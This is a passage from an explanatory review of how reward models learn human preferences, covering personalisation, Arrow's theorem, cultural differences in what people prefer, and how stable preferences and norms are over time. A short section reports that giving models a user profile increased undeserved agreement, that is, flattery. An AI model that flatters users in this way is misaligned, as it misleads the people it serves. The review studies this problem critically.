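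Age and sex were poor substitutes for a person's ratings. The model's summary of someone's taste in art accounted for more than 80% of the variation in how much people preferred abstract works, but contained almost no information about age, sex or declared interest in art. This may help explain why Zhou and colleagues gained so little by asking GPT-4o to imagine being a New York lawyer. It also suggests that training one reward model per country would bring limited gains, since people within a country differ too.

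A language model could also infer a new user's taste from a few choices in its prompt, without retraining. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove that a simple one-layer model can fail at this even with unlimited choices. If a person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, enough varied comparisons do determine the weights, so the failure comes from the restricted way this small model processes them. Sun, Xu and Wei therefore overstate the problem when they call it a fundamental limit of comparisons. They propose recording how long people take to choose, because a quick choice suggests a strong preference. That could reduce the number of comparisons needed, but it requires collecting more data about each user's behaviour.

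Personalisation creates privacy risks even if the company keeps its records secure. If an assistant keeps telling one user jokes about hospitals, anyone who sees the jokes may guess why. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in tests on several personalisation systems, an observer could infer stored information from the system's behaviour without access to the records. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) adds that guarantees about the model alone, such as that it has not memorised a user's data, do not protect the whole system. Higashi withheld the profiles of individual raters because employers or governments could misuse them.

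A reward that follows one person's preferences can also reward flattery, since that person may like to be told they are right. Learning this preference seems harmful in a way that learning a taste for dark humour does not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models a profile of the user increased undeserved agreement even without further training.

### The case for a shared standard

For some behaviour, holding the model to a single standard is better than trying to satisfy each user. If someone wants help writing cruel jokes about a classmate, the answer also affects the classmate, who has no say in it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could mean catering to people with extreme views. A single standard also works for new users, needs no personal data and lets outsiders check whether the model follows it.

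Companies may reasonably choose a fixed rule for questions that divide people, such as refusing whenever some users think an answer would be unsafe, or asking what the user meant when a request is unclear. AI judges can penalise models for following such rules. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. In the 21 cases where people would probably disagree about whether to refuse, the benchmark's judge always preferred the reply that complied. A model asked for clarification on six of the unclear requests, and its reply lost in five of them. Training on that judge's preferences would make a model less likely to follow the developer's rule.

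If labellers vote on the standard, the problem of combining their votes returns. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four modest conditions. The method should work whatever rankings people have. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking should put A above B. The group's order of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. No single person should always get their way.

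The Borda count fails the third demand, as the example of joke C showed. Deciding each pair by majority vote satisfies it, but may not produce a ranking. Suppose a third of people rank three jokes A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent all three majority preferences. A Bradley-Terry reward model would give all three jokes the same score, as if nobody had a preference.

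Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so one way around it is to ask people how much they like each joke. Ratings out of ten would have shown that B was the best of the three jokes in the earlier example. But one person's 9 may mean the same as another's 6, and a fan of A who knew how the system worked could give B a zero to help A win.

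## Do preferences learned in one culture hold in another?

A single standard has to be based on somebody's judgements, and the people who make them often live in only a few countries. Whether this matters depends on three questions. Do people in different places prefer different replies? Can a reward model trained on one population predict the choices of another? Does preference training move a model towards some populations' views? Researchers have good evidence on the first, patchier evidence on the second and very little on the third.

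### Differences between countries and within them

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations, recorded in late 2023, between 21 language models and 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening message and received replies from up to four models. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with their favourite. The researchers asked participants for a mixture of conversations about controversial topics, topics that mattered to them, and anything else they liked.

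The models' rankings varied by region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. But rankings also varied considerably between random samples of 100 people, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

Participants in different regions also asked about different things. Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics but not on open-ended ones. A model could therefore rank higher in one region because of what people there ask about, even if people in all regions have the same preferences. But Kirk and colleagues found that people who asked the same question still preferred different replies, including a group of seven religious and seven non-religious people who had asked whether God exists.

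*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that avoids the problem of different prompts by drawing them all from one set of 60 everyday requests, translated into local languages. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between ready-made replies to 20 of the requests.

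The main analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression. Each request had one reply for each end of a scale and a third that took a balanced position. If someone is struggling with a loss, for instance, one reply might offer the support of their faith and another might say that healing takes time.

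In all five countries, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Nationality is therefore a weak predictor of which reply someone will like. This fits Higashi's finding that age and sex were poor substitutes for a person's own ratings of art.

The 21 language models the team tested varied much less. In English, almost all their replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of people's preferences fell within the range the models covered. The replies leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and security-minded replies.

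### What labellers never get to compare

This uniformity can also affect preference data. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew four replies independently from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply, and 30% contained one that emphasised security. If all four replies to a grieving user are secular, a religious labeller can choose the best-worded one but cannot show a preference for a religious reply. A reward model trained on those choices gets no direct evidence about how labellers would judge religious replies. Similarly, if every candidate joke were dry and ironic, people who love slapstick could not choose it.

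Asking the model for four replies that represent diverse values, all in one request, raised the shares to 60% and 53%. The team then tested whether the extra variety helped with training. A GPT-4o judge labelled replies to PRISM's prompts as if it always preferred one of the four values, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama models on its choices. When the replies were PRISM's originals, which came from 21 models, fine-tuning barely changed the Llama models' values, and the fine-tuned models beat the versions without fine-tuning only about half the time. When a single Llama model had written deliberately varied replies, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time.

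This experiment shows that a model can fail to learn a preference even when every label in its training data reflects it. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would rate the trained models.

The team used deliberately varied replies to build Community Alignment, a larger dataset of real people's choices.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
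|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Opening prompts | Written by participants | Some set in advance, some written by participants |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Replies to the first prompt | Independent samples from different models | Three written to differ and one ordinary Llama reply |

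PRISM covers more of the world, but Community Alignment is better for separating differences in taste from differences in what people ask. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's reactions to the same replies.

### Predicting another country's choices

A reward model trained on one country's preferences can score well in a second country and still miss every difference between the two. Suppose people in the two countries prefer the same response in 80 of every 100 pairs. A model that predicts the first country's preferences perfectly will be right 80% of the time in the second, and all its errors will be on the pairs where the countries differ.

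*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM ratings to test two general reward models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the 8-billion-parameter one from Tülu 3, in seven countries. The researchers then trained a separate copy of each model on each country's ratings. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Country | OpenAssistant, general | OpenAssistant, country-trained | Tülu 3, general | Tülu 3, country-trained |
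|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 61.5% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 61.6% | 65.7% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 51.6% | 52.2% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 62.6% | 62.9% |

The small general model was right 64.1% of the time in South Africa but hardly better than guessing in Mexico. Training on a country's own ratings added 3.6 points on average, though it made the South African model worse. With Tülu 3, this training added only 0.3 points. In Chile, the larger general model did better than the small model, even after the small model was trained on Chilean ratings. The small model's low score there therefore probably came more from its own weakness than from unusual Chilean tastes.

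The differences between countries may also be partly noise. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of about 122 pairs for Mexico and 281 for South Africa, which would give margins of error of roughly nine and six points. The true margins are wider because many pairs came from the same person. Oh and colleagues put 15% of each country's participants in the test set, so a country with 40 participants would have only six people in its test set.

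Some pairs are also much harder to predict than others. One Chilean participant rated two replies 94 and 93, and the researchers treated the first as preferred. Preferences will look harder to predict in a country where people often give such close ratings, whatever its culture. Participants also chose their own topics. They wrote in English even in Chile and Mexico, so the test is weak evidence about preferences among replies in Spanish.

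It is also unclear how much of the benefit of country training came from learning about the country. The extra training may have taught the reward model to judge short replies, since PRISM's researchers had told the models to stay within 50 words. Training on Canadian ratings and testing on Chilean ones would help separate the two explanations, but the paper's comparisons use either a general model or data from the same country.

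Oh and colleagues' own method concentrates on what is distinctive about a country. First, it removes pairs on which the general model already agrees with the country's raters. Then it gives each remaining pair a weight:

W = min(1, exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β)),

where r is the general model's score and β sets how quickly the weight falls. This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty. With β = 1, a pair that the general model orders wrongly by half a point gets a weight of 0.61, and one it orders wrongly by three points gets 0.05. The reasoning is that a small disagreement may reflect a real difference in taste, while a huge one is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme opinion. One of the most extreme examples involved a reply about slicing a cheesecake that turned into computer code halfway through.

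Removing the pairs without weighting the rest lowered the small model's average accuracy to 46.9%, worse than guessing, because the training data no longer contained most of the preferences that the country's raters shared with everyone else. Those shared preferences are most of what a reward model for a new country has to learn. Removing the pairs and weighting the rest gave an accuracy of 62.7% at the default settings and 63.4% after tuning, compared with 62.1% for ordinary country training.

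### Does a reward model know the local norms?

Another way to test reward models is to check whether they can identify replies that suit a particular culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 8,576 prompts for ten cultures, each with its own language. The prompts cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language, including idioms. A reward model must pick the best of four replies, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

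The best model, a large version of Qwen3 acting as a judge, averaged 76.5%. It scored higher in German (83.4%) than in English (71.5%) or Arabic (69.9%). Across models, scores were generally higher and more consistent in languages with more training data. Values were the hardest category.

However, strong language models wrote the "preferred" replies using reference material about the right culture, and other replies using material about the wrong one. People didn't vote on the replies, though human annotators checked 200 sets for each culture and mostly agreed with the labels. The benchmark therefore measures whether a reward model can recognise a culturally accurate answer, not which of two accurate answers people in that culture would prefer.

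Some reward models seemed to rely on superficial cues. One study changed the central cultural fact in a reply and compared the effect on its score with the effect of rewording the reply, translating it or removing the name of the culture. The best models' scores changed most when the fact changed, but weaker models' scores changed more with the superficial edits. In a separate test with replies in ten languages, scores also depended on the language, even when the meaning was the same. A policy trained on such a reward could learn to name the culture or switch language without giving more appropriate replies.

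The benchmark seems useful for choosing a reward model. The team used reinforcement learning to train the same 8-billion-parameter model once with each of 17 reward models. The reward models' benchmark scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in how well the trained models did on tests of cultural ability. Scores on a general benchmark translated into many languages accounted for less than 10%.

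Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, trained a reward model specifically to judge behaviour in social situations. They turned about 1,600 written norms from 19 cultures into stories that left the norm unstated. In one story, colleagues in Germany give someone a farewell gift at work, and the norm is to open it in front of them. General reward models preferred a reply that suggested thanking everyone warmly and opening the gift later in private, which was polite but broke the norm.

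The team then used best-of-16 sampling on CultureForest, a separate benchmark of social situations. Choosing replies at random gave a score of 56.9. All seven general reward models scored lower than that, between 54.5 and 56.2, while the larger CRISP model scored 60.2. On the team's own test, however, general reward models mostly did better than random choice, so they can be of some use for cultural questions.

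Training a policy on the wrong reward did much more damage. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 56.2 on CultureForest before training, 24.0 after reinforcement learning with a general reward model, and 57.6 after training with CRISP instead. Part of the drop might come from badly formatted replies, which the researchers blame for a much smaller drop elsewhere. CRISP raised a weaker model's score by 11.9 points but barely changed the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

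GPT-5.6 Sol was given the relevant written norm when it scored the team's own test, and its ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as those agreed with one another. But a person can know that Germans usually open gifts immediately and still prefer advice that says to wait. CRISP learned to follow published descriptions of cultures, which helps avoid offence but may not predict what individuals like.

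Models may not yet predict one audience's taste in writing well enough for anyone to test whether their predictions hold for another. *Beyond Correctness* tested models on 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts across eight genres. Both texts in each pair were grammatical, factually accurate and similar in length. Standard reward models did little better than guessing, and language models that judged the pairs without special training averaged 53.9%.

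### Does preference training favour some countries' views?

The lean towards secular values that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found in 21 models could have come from pretraining, SFT or preference training. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) was an early comparison of models before and after alignment training. The training improved models' abilities in several languages but also created disparities between English dialects and in how well the models reflected opinions from different countries.

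Preference training has no built-in bias towards particular values. In the Llama experiments, it could move a model towards traditional or secular values, depending on what the judge preferred, as long as the replies were varied enough. Any bias towards one population's values must therefore come from the data, the judges or the model's starting point.

In a more recent comparison, *Culture-Aware Humorous Captioning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write funny captions for images in either a "Western" or an "Eastern" cultural context. They first trained it to imitate 3,000 Western captions. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a language model ranked the Qwen3 model's captions, with an added penalty for known kinds of bad caption. Finally, they trained it to imitate 1,000 examples, 80% of them Eastern. The scores below are out of ten.

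| Stage | Western humour | Western cultural fit | Eastern humour | Eastern cultural fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.41 | 5.49 | 6.63 | 5.22 |
| SFT on Western captions | 6.25 | 6.13 | 5.98 | 5.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.47 | 6.59 | 5.97 | 5.40 |
| With the added penalty | 6.65 | 6.62 | 5.97 | 5.43 |
| SFT on mostly Eastern captions | 6.67 | 6.63 | 6.68 | 6.30 |

Reinforcement learning with the penalty raised the Western humour score by 0.40 but did not raise the Eastern one. The Eastern score had already dropped when the model learned to imitate Western captions. A small amount of Eastern data reversed the drop, but the final Eastern humour score was only 0.05 higher than before any training. Most of the lasting gain for Eastern captions was in cultural fit.

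This is direct evidence that a gain in humour for one audience may not carry over to another, but it's limited. Language models wrote the training captions, and a language model scored 80% of the test, while people scored the rest. Xu and colleagues also used English for every Western caption and Chinese for every Eastern one, which they acknowledge makes language and culture hard to separate. Imitating thousands of English captions may simply have made the model worse at being funny in Chinese.

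### Why a language transfers more easily than a taste

Preference training often carries over between languages. Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues reported in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) that training on preferences in some languages could improve replies in others. This is plausible because people in many places want a reply that answers the question and is easy to follow. A model that learns to write such replies in English can do the same in Korean without learning anything new about Korean readers.

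But the preferences are still those of the original labellers. In the earlier example, 60% of labellers preferred joke A, and a policy trained on their votes with β = 0.1 told it 98% of the time. If only 40% of people in a second country prefer joke A, about 40% of users there will hear their favourite, compared with about 60% in the first country. Even a perfect translation of joke A would not raise the second country's share. The better the training transfers between languages, the more consistently the model will tell users there the first country's favourite.

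Countries that share a language can have different norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as flirting or laughing out loud, were in each of ten situations. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but their ratings differed. None of the models could reproduce these differences, whether prompted in English or in Arabic.

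GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were good at estimating which behaviours people within a society find more acceptable than others. On average, their estimates correlated with a society's ratings at between 0.83 and 0.87. They were much worse at estimating the differences between societies. Their estimates varied less than half as much from one society to another as the actual ratings did. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies was only between 0.23 and 0.33.

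Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing, 0.28 for laughing out loud and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which would give models more to learn from. If so, models may be better at predicting which jokes are taboo in a country than when a joke is welcome there.

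Asking the models in the local language raised the correlations slightly, by between 0.04 and 0.12, in a test with 16 societies. It also made the models' estimates vary more between societies, but in a closer test of four countries, the extra variation matched the real differences better for only two of the models.

When the researchers didn't name a society, three of the models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia. These answers were not especially close to Americans' survey answers, so a model's default answers can resemble its estimates of American norms more than the norms themselves.

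The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and about 70% of participants in the average society were students. More importantly for RLHF, the study tested only finished models, so it can't show whether preference training reduced their knowledge of cultural differences or whether they never had it. The models' task was to estimate other people's ratings, so the results also don't show what the models would do in a conversation.

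Eriksson and colleagues also tested whether the models could estimate how norms had changed. They compared the recent survey with one from 2000 to 2003, using the 26 societies and 120 scenarios that appeared in both, and asked each model to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier. Always guessing that a behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right 56% of the time. Gemini got the direction right 65% of the time, and the other three models 46% to 52%. Even without the scenarios about listening to music on headphones, where the change is well known, Gemini's estimates had a correlation of 0.35 with the measured changes, while those of the other models had almost none.

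## How much do people's preferences and norms change over time?

Eriksson and colleagues could measure changes in norms because they had two comparable surveys. The data used to train models rarely allow this. Suppose that 60% of a company's labellers prefer joke A to joke B in March, and only 50% do in September. At least five different things could have caused this drop, even though it looks like preference drift, a change in the preferences that the data are meant to represent.

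| Cause | In the joke example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | Labellers waver between the jokes, and more of them happened to pick A in March | Asking the same people again soon afterwards |
| Preferences formed while answering | The September labellers had just read fifty similar jokes and were tired of them | Varying what people do before they choose |
| A lasting change of mind | Some labellers stopped liking A and never went back | Asking the same people at least three times |
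| A change in who is labelling | The company hired a younger team | Keeping records of who gave each label |
| A change in a society's norms | The public came to see A as offensive | Repeating a survey with representative samples |

Chance could easily produce a ten-point fall with 100 labellers each time, but almost never would with 1,000. A large sample can therefore rule out random inconsistency, but not any of the other four causes.

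### Changing answers within two weeks

Some of the most detailed evidence on inconsistency comes from choices about kidney transplants. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as their years on the waiting list, number of children and drinking habits. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of those completed all five. The sessions were about two days apart on average, and the study lasted up to two weeks.

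Each session had 60 choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients and facts each time so that people would not recognise the repeated choices. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

These percentages represent more inconsistency than they may seem to. Someone who answered the same question ten times by flipping a coin would differ from their own most common answer only about 38% of the time. If a person departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), which happens to match the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

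An earlier, smaller kidney study had similar results. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people changed their answers 10% to 18% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between individuals.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes were more than random noise, because people were less consistent when they found a choice difficult, weighed more facts or took longer to decide. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because a Bradley-Terry model with fixed scores also predicts that link. In such a model, small random influences matter most when two options are almost equally good.

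The team's other test gives better evidence of real change. For each person and session, they fitted a simple statistical model to the 60 choices, then measured how often the models from two sessions agreed about new pairs of patients, after allowing for chance. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). Sixty choices are too few to fit a precise model, so two models of the same person would disagree somewhat even if the person had not changed. But this imprecision should not increase with the time between sessions, so the decline probably reflects a small real change.

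Keswani and colleagues then tested how well AI models could predict people's choices. They compared the 153 people who were below the median on both kinds of stability with the 147 who were above it on both. With a separate Bradley-Terry model for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. With a single GPT-2 model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points, but this model made more errors for every group.

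Prediction errors for the unstable group also increased with time since training in three of four tests. The increase was smaller for everyone else. Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the unstable group. They picked people whose answers and fitted models kept changing, who were bound to be harder to predict.

The study covers days, so it can't show how much people change over years. It also can't show how consistent people are about humour, because a joke usually depends on surprise, and someone who has read it ten times may find it less funny than at first.

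### Preferences that form during the task

People who gave stable answers to the repeated kidney questions tended to rely on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have been tired and taken shortcuts, or they may have started without a clear view and worked out what mattered to them by making the choices, which psychologists call preference construction. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer would want to ignore the later answers if people were tired, but prefer them if people had thought the matter through.

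What people do beforehand can also affect how funny a joke seems. In *Humor comprehension and appreciation*, 238 Italian adults rated 20 jokes. Those who first did a task testing whether they understood the jokes found them less funny than those who only rated them. A company that started asking labellers to explain each joke before judging it might therefore see funniness ratings fall, even though nobody's sense of humour had changed. If the task spoiled some jokes more than others, it could also change which joke labellers preferred in a comparison.

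### When people change their minds for good

Two answers from the same person can't show whether a change has lasted, but three can, at least across a large group. Suppose someone calls a joke harmless in 2010 and offensive in 2012. If they really changed their mind, the 2012 answer is the better predictor of what they will say in 2014. If they were just in a bad mood in 2012, the two earlier answers predict it equally well.

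Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They compared two accounts of how a person's answer y changes from one interview to the next:

settled dispositions: y_t = U + v_t

active updating: y_t = y_(t−1) + v_t

Here U is the person's fixed tendency and v_t is whatever influences them at time t. Under the settled account, that influence disappears before the next interview. Under the updating account, it becomes part of the starting point for the next answer. To tell them apart, Kiley and Vaisey predicted the third answer from the first two:

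expected y_3 = α + β[φy_2 + (1 − φ)y_1].

The weight φ is near 0.5 if both earlier answers are equally informative, which suggests settled dispositions, and closer to 1 if the more recent answer is more informative, which suggests lasting change.

They applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the others showed only weak signs. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and in public behaviour and beliefs about high-profile issues.

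The result held up in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), which used more of the data. They tested each question separately in each of three groups of respondents, 536 cases in all. The settled account fitted better in 71% of cases and the updating account in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The method did detect lasting change where it should be obvious, such as in whether people had a gun at home.

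Four years may be too short to catch many changes of mind. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer studies that people's attitudes change after major life transitions. Kiley and Vaisey also had no data on tastes, such as musical styles, and a sense of humour may be less settled than a view on free speech. Still, when one labeller answers the same question differently from before, the safest first guess is that the change is temporary.

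### How jokes age

Reactions to a topical joke can change within weeks. For *The Rise and Fall of Humor*, McGraw, Williams and Warren (2014) had 1,064 people rate three tweets from a parody account that posted as Hurricane Sandy, which hit the north-eastern United States in October 2012. A different group rated the tweets on each of ten dates.

People found the tweets fairly funny the day before the storm made landfall, and less funny as the damage became clear. Ratings were lowest 15 days after landfall, peaked at 36 days and were low again at 99 days. The researchers explain this with the theory that people laugh when something seems both wrong and harmless. Soon after a disaster, jokes about it feel too threatening. Much later, the disaster no longer feels threatening enough for the jokes to be funny.

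The study used one storm and three tweets, and other events during those weeks could have affected the ratings. Close replications that follow jokes about another disaster over time are hard to find. *Coronavirus Disease Stress Among Italian Healthcare Workers* describes a related Italian survey of 1,751 people about Covid-19 humour. People's perceived risk of infection, their distance from the centre of the outbreak and the number of friends or relatives infected all affected how they responded to the jokes. But the survey compared people in different situations, so it doesn't show that the same jokes became funnier or less funny over time.

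Evidence about how comedy ages over decades is much weaker. Far Out's *The most badly aged comedy in cinema history, according to science* reports that ratings of the Eddie Murphy version of *The Nutty Professor* fell 19.3% between 1995 and 2023. The film came out in 1996, so the starting date can't be right. More importantly, ratings could fall without any viewer changing their mind, because the people who rate an old film today may differ from those who rated it when it was new. Many of the first raters had probably chosen to see it in a cinema.

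### When a society's norms change

Norms can change a lot over a few decades. Kiley and Vaisey note that in 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few supported one that the General Social Survey dropped the question.

Support for same-sex marriage rose even faster. According to Gallup, 27% of Americans supported its legalisation in 1996, 42% in 2004 and 61% in 2016. Support reached 71% in 2022, but Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts it at 65% in May 2026.

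If most adults rarely change their minds for good, norms must change mainly because younger generations replace older ones, but many adults must have changed their minds about same-sex marriage. People who turned 18 after 1996 made up a little under half of American adults in 2022. Even if all of them had supported same-sex marriage, nearly half of the older adults would also have had to support it for total support to reach 71%. In 1996, only about a quarter of all adults did. This fits the General Social Survey results, where some questions about gay rights were among the exceptions that showed lasting change.

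Other norms have barely changed. In Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, 7% of Americans considered it morally acceptable for married people to have an affair in 2001, and 8% did in 2025. Over the same period, acceptance of gay or lesbian relations rose from 40% to 64%. A joke that relies on the audience disapproving of adultery is therefore more likely to still work after 25 years than one that relies on disapproval of gay couples.

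National averages can also hide changes within one group. Among Republicans, support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while among Democrats it stayed at 87%. Some of the Republican decline could come from people who support same-sex marriage leaving the party, because each poll uses a new sample and records respondents' party at the time.

A change of labellers could easily look like a change in norms. If half of a company's labellers were Democrats and half were Republicans, and their views matched their parties' 2026 figures, 62% would support same-sex marriage. If the company then hired more Democrats until they made up 70% of its labellers, support would rise to 72%. That ten-point rise is larger than the national decline since 2022, and in the opposite direction.

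Even representative polls may take a few years to show whether a change will last. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of the 20 behaviours it tracks fell by six to nine points between 2025 and 2026. Acceptance of birth control, which had been steady for years, dropped from 90% to 83%.

### Which changes should training follow?

Developers should average out random inconsistency, but collecting more labels only solves part of the problem. Suppose 90 in 100 people really prefer joke A, but each person picks the joke they like less in 20% of comparisons. A will win 74% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and more labels would only make that 74% estimate more precise. To get closer to the true 90%, developers need to ask the same people several times or estimate how often they are inconsistent.

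When the mix of labellers changes, developers should correct for it unless the model's users have changed in the same way. They can, for example, give more weight to groups that the data underrepresent. But if a chatbot becomes popular with teenagers, hiring younger labellers may make the data more accurate.

Preferences that labellers form while answering are harder to deal with. A labeller who has read fifty puns in a row is a poor judge of what someone will enjoy hearing once, so developers should discount the effects of boredom. But if a labeller needs a few examples to notice that a joke is cruel, the later judgement may be better.

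Training should usually follow lasting changes. If one person's taste changes, a personalised model should change with it, but a general-purpose model need not change much. If a society comes to find a kind of joke offensive, a general-purpose model should adjust. How quickly it should respond depends on the subject. Waiting five years to confirm a trend makes sense for attitudes to marriage but is too slow for jokes about last month's storm. Giving recent labels more weight would help a model keep up with both slow and fast changes, but would also make it more sensitive to passing moods and to changes in the labelling team.

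A developer can't tell from choices alone which of these changes has happened. If a labeller picks A in March and B in September, the data look the same whether the labeller was tired, had reconsidered or had picked at random. Data like InstructGPT's would seldom include a second answer to the same question from the same labeller. Developers can separate temporary changes from lasting ones by repeating questions, and can detect a change in the team by recording who answered, but neither method shows a person's reasons.

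Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. This would help, but people don't always know why they chose as they did. The team asked participants who had completed all five sessions which facts had mattered most to them, and the answers did not always match their choices.

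## Do trained models keep up when norms change?

People once widely considered "queer" a slur, but many LGBT+ people now use it to describe themselves. A model trained mainly on older text might treat every use of the word as abuse. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. Drawing on work that Bender and colleagues published the same year, they warn that a model that isn't updated will keep reproducing the norms of one community at one time, which they call value lock-in.

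One proposed remedy is to keep updating models with newer and broader data. There is evidence that language models are worse at predicting text written after their training period, and that updating them helps but making them larger does not. Newer data can't settle every case, though. Some reclaimed slurs are acceptable only when members of the group use them, so a model also needs to know who is speaking.

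RLHF adds a second snapshot of norms, because the preference data may be older or newer than the pretraining text. A model could learn from last year's articles that a word has been reclaimed, and from five-year-old preference comparisons to avoid it.

### Predicting how opinion has changed

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict changes in a country's attitudes. It used 408 questions from two surveys, the World Values Survey (1995 to 2022) and the International Social Survey Programme (1985 to 2022). The questions covered subjects such as religion, gender roles and trust, and the answers came from 72 countries. Each of the 10,360 test items paired one country's answers to a question in an earlier year with its answers to the same question in a later year.

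The researchers asked six models to estimate what percentage of people in a named country and year would choose each answer. They then asked again with only the year changed. To compare two sets of answers, they used a measure called the normalised Wasserstein distance. For K evenly spaced options it is

W = [ |F₁(1) − F₂(1)| + … + |F₁(K−1) − F₂(K−1)| ] / (K − 1),

where F(j) is the share of people who chose option j or an earlier one. W is 0 if the answers are the same and 1 if everyone moves from one end of the scale to the other. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. The three cumulative shares rose by 12, 32 and 31 points, so W was about 0.25.

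Saha and colleagues also asked each question without a year. For each model, they kept the three-quarters of questions on which this undated guess came closest to the answers from at least one survey year. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the real answers. The table gives the range across the six models.

| Real change (W) | Both years accurate | Both accurate if the undated guess is used twice | Same prediction for both years | Predicted change as a share of real change |
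|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 54–80% | 64–88% | – | – |
| 0.03 to 0.10 | 44–66% | 48–68% | 16–56% | 60–95% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 23–37% | 16–25% | 12–46% | 38–50% |
| 0.20 or more | 10–20% | 0% | 10–33% | 26–40% |

The last column gives medians and leaves out cases where the model made the same prediction for both years.

The fall in accuracy down the table is partly a result of the test's design, because a single guess can be within 0.10 of the correct value for both years when opinion hardly changes, but not when it changes by more than 0.20. The last column is better evidence that the models' predictions are too static, since they predicted less than half of the larger changes.

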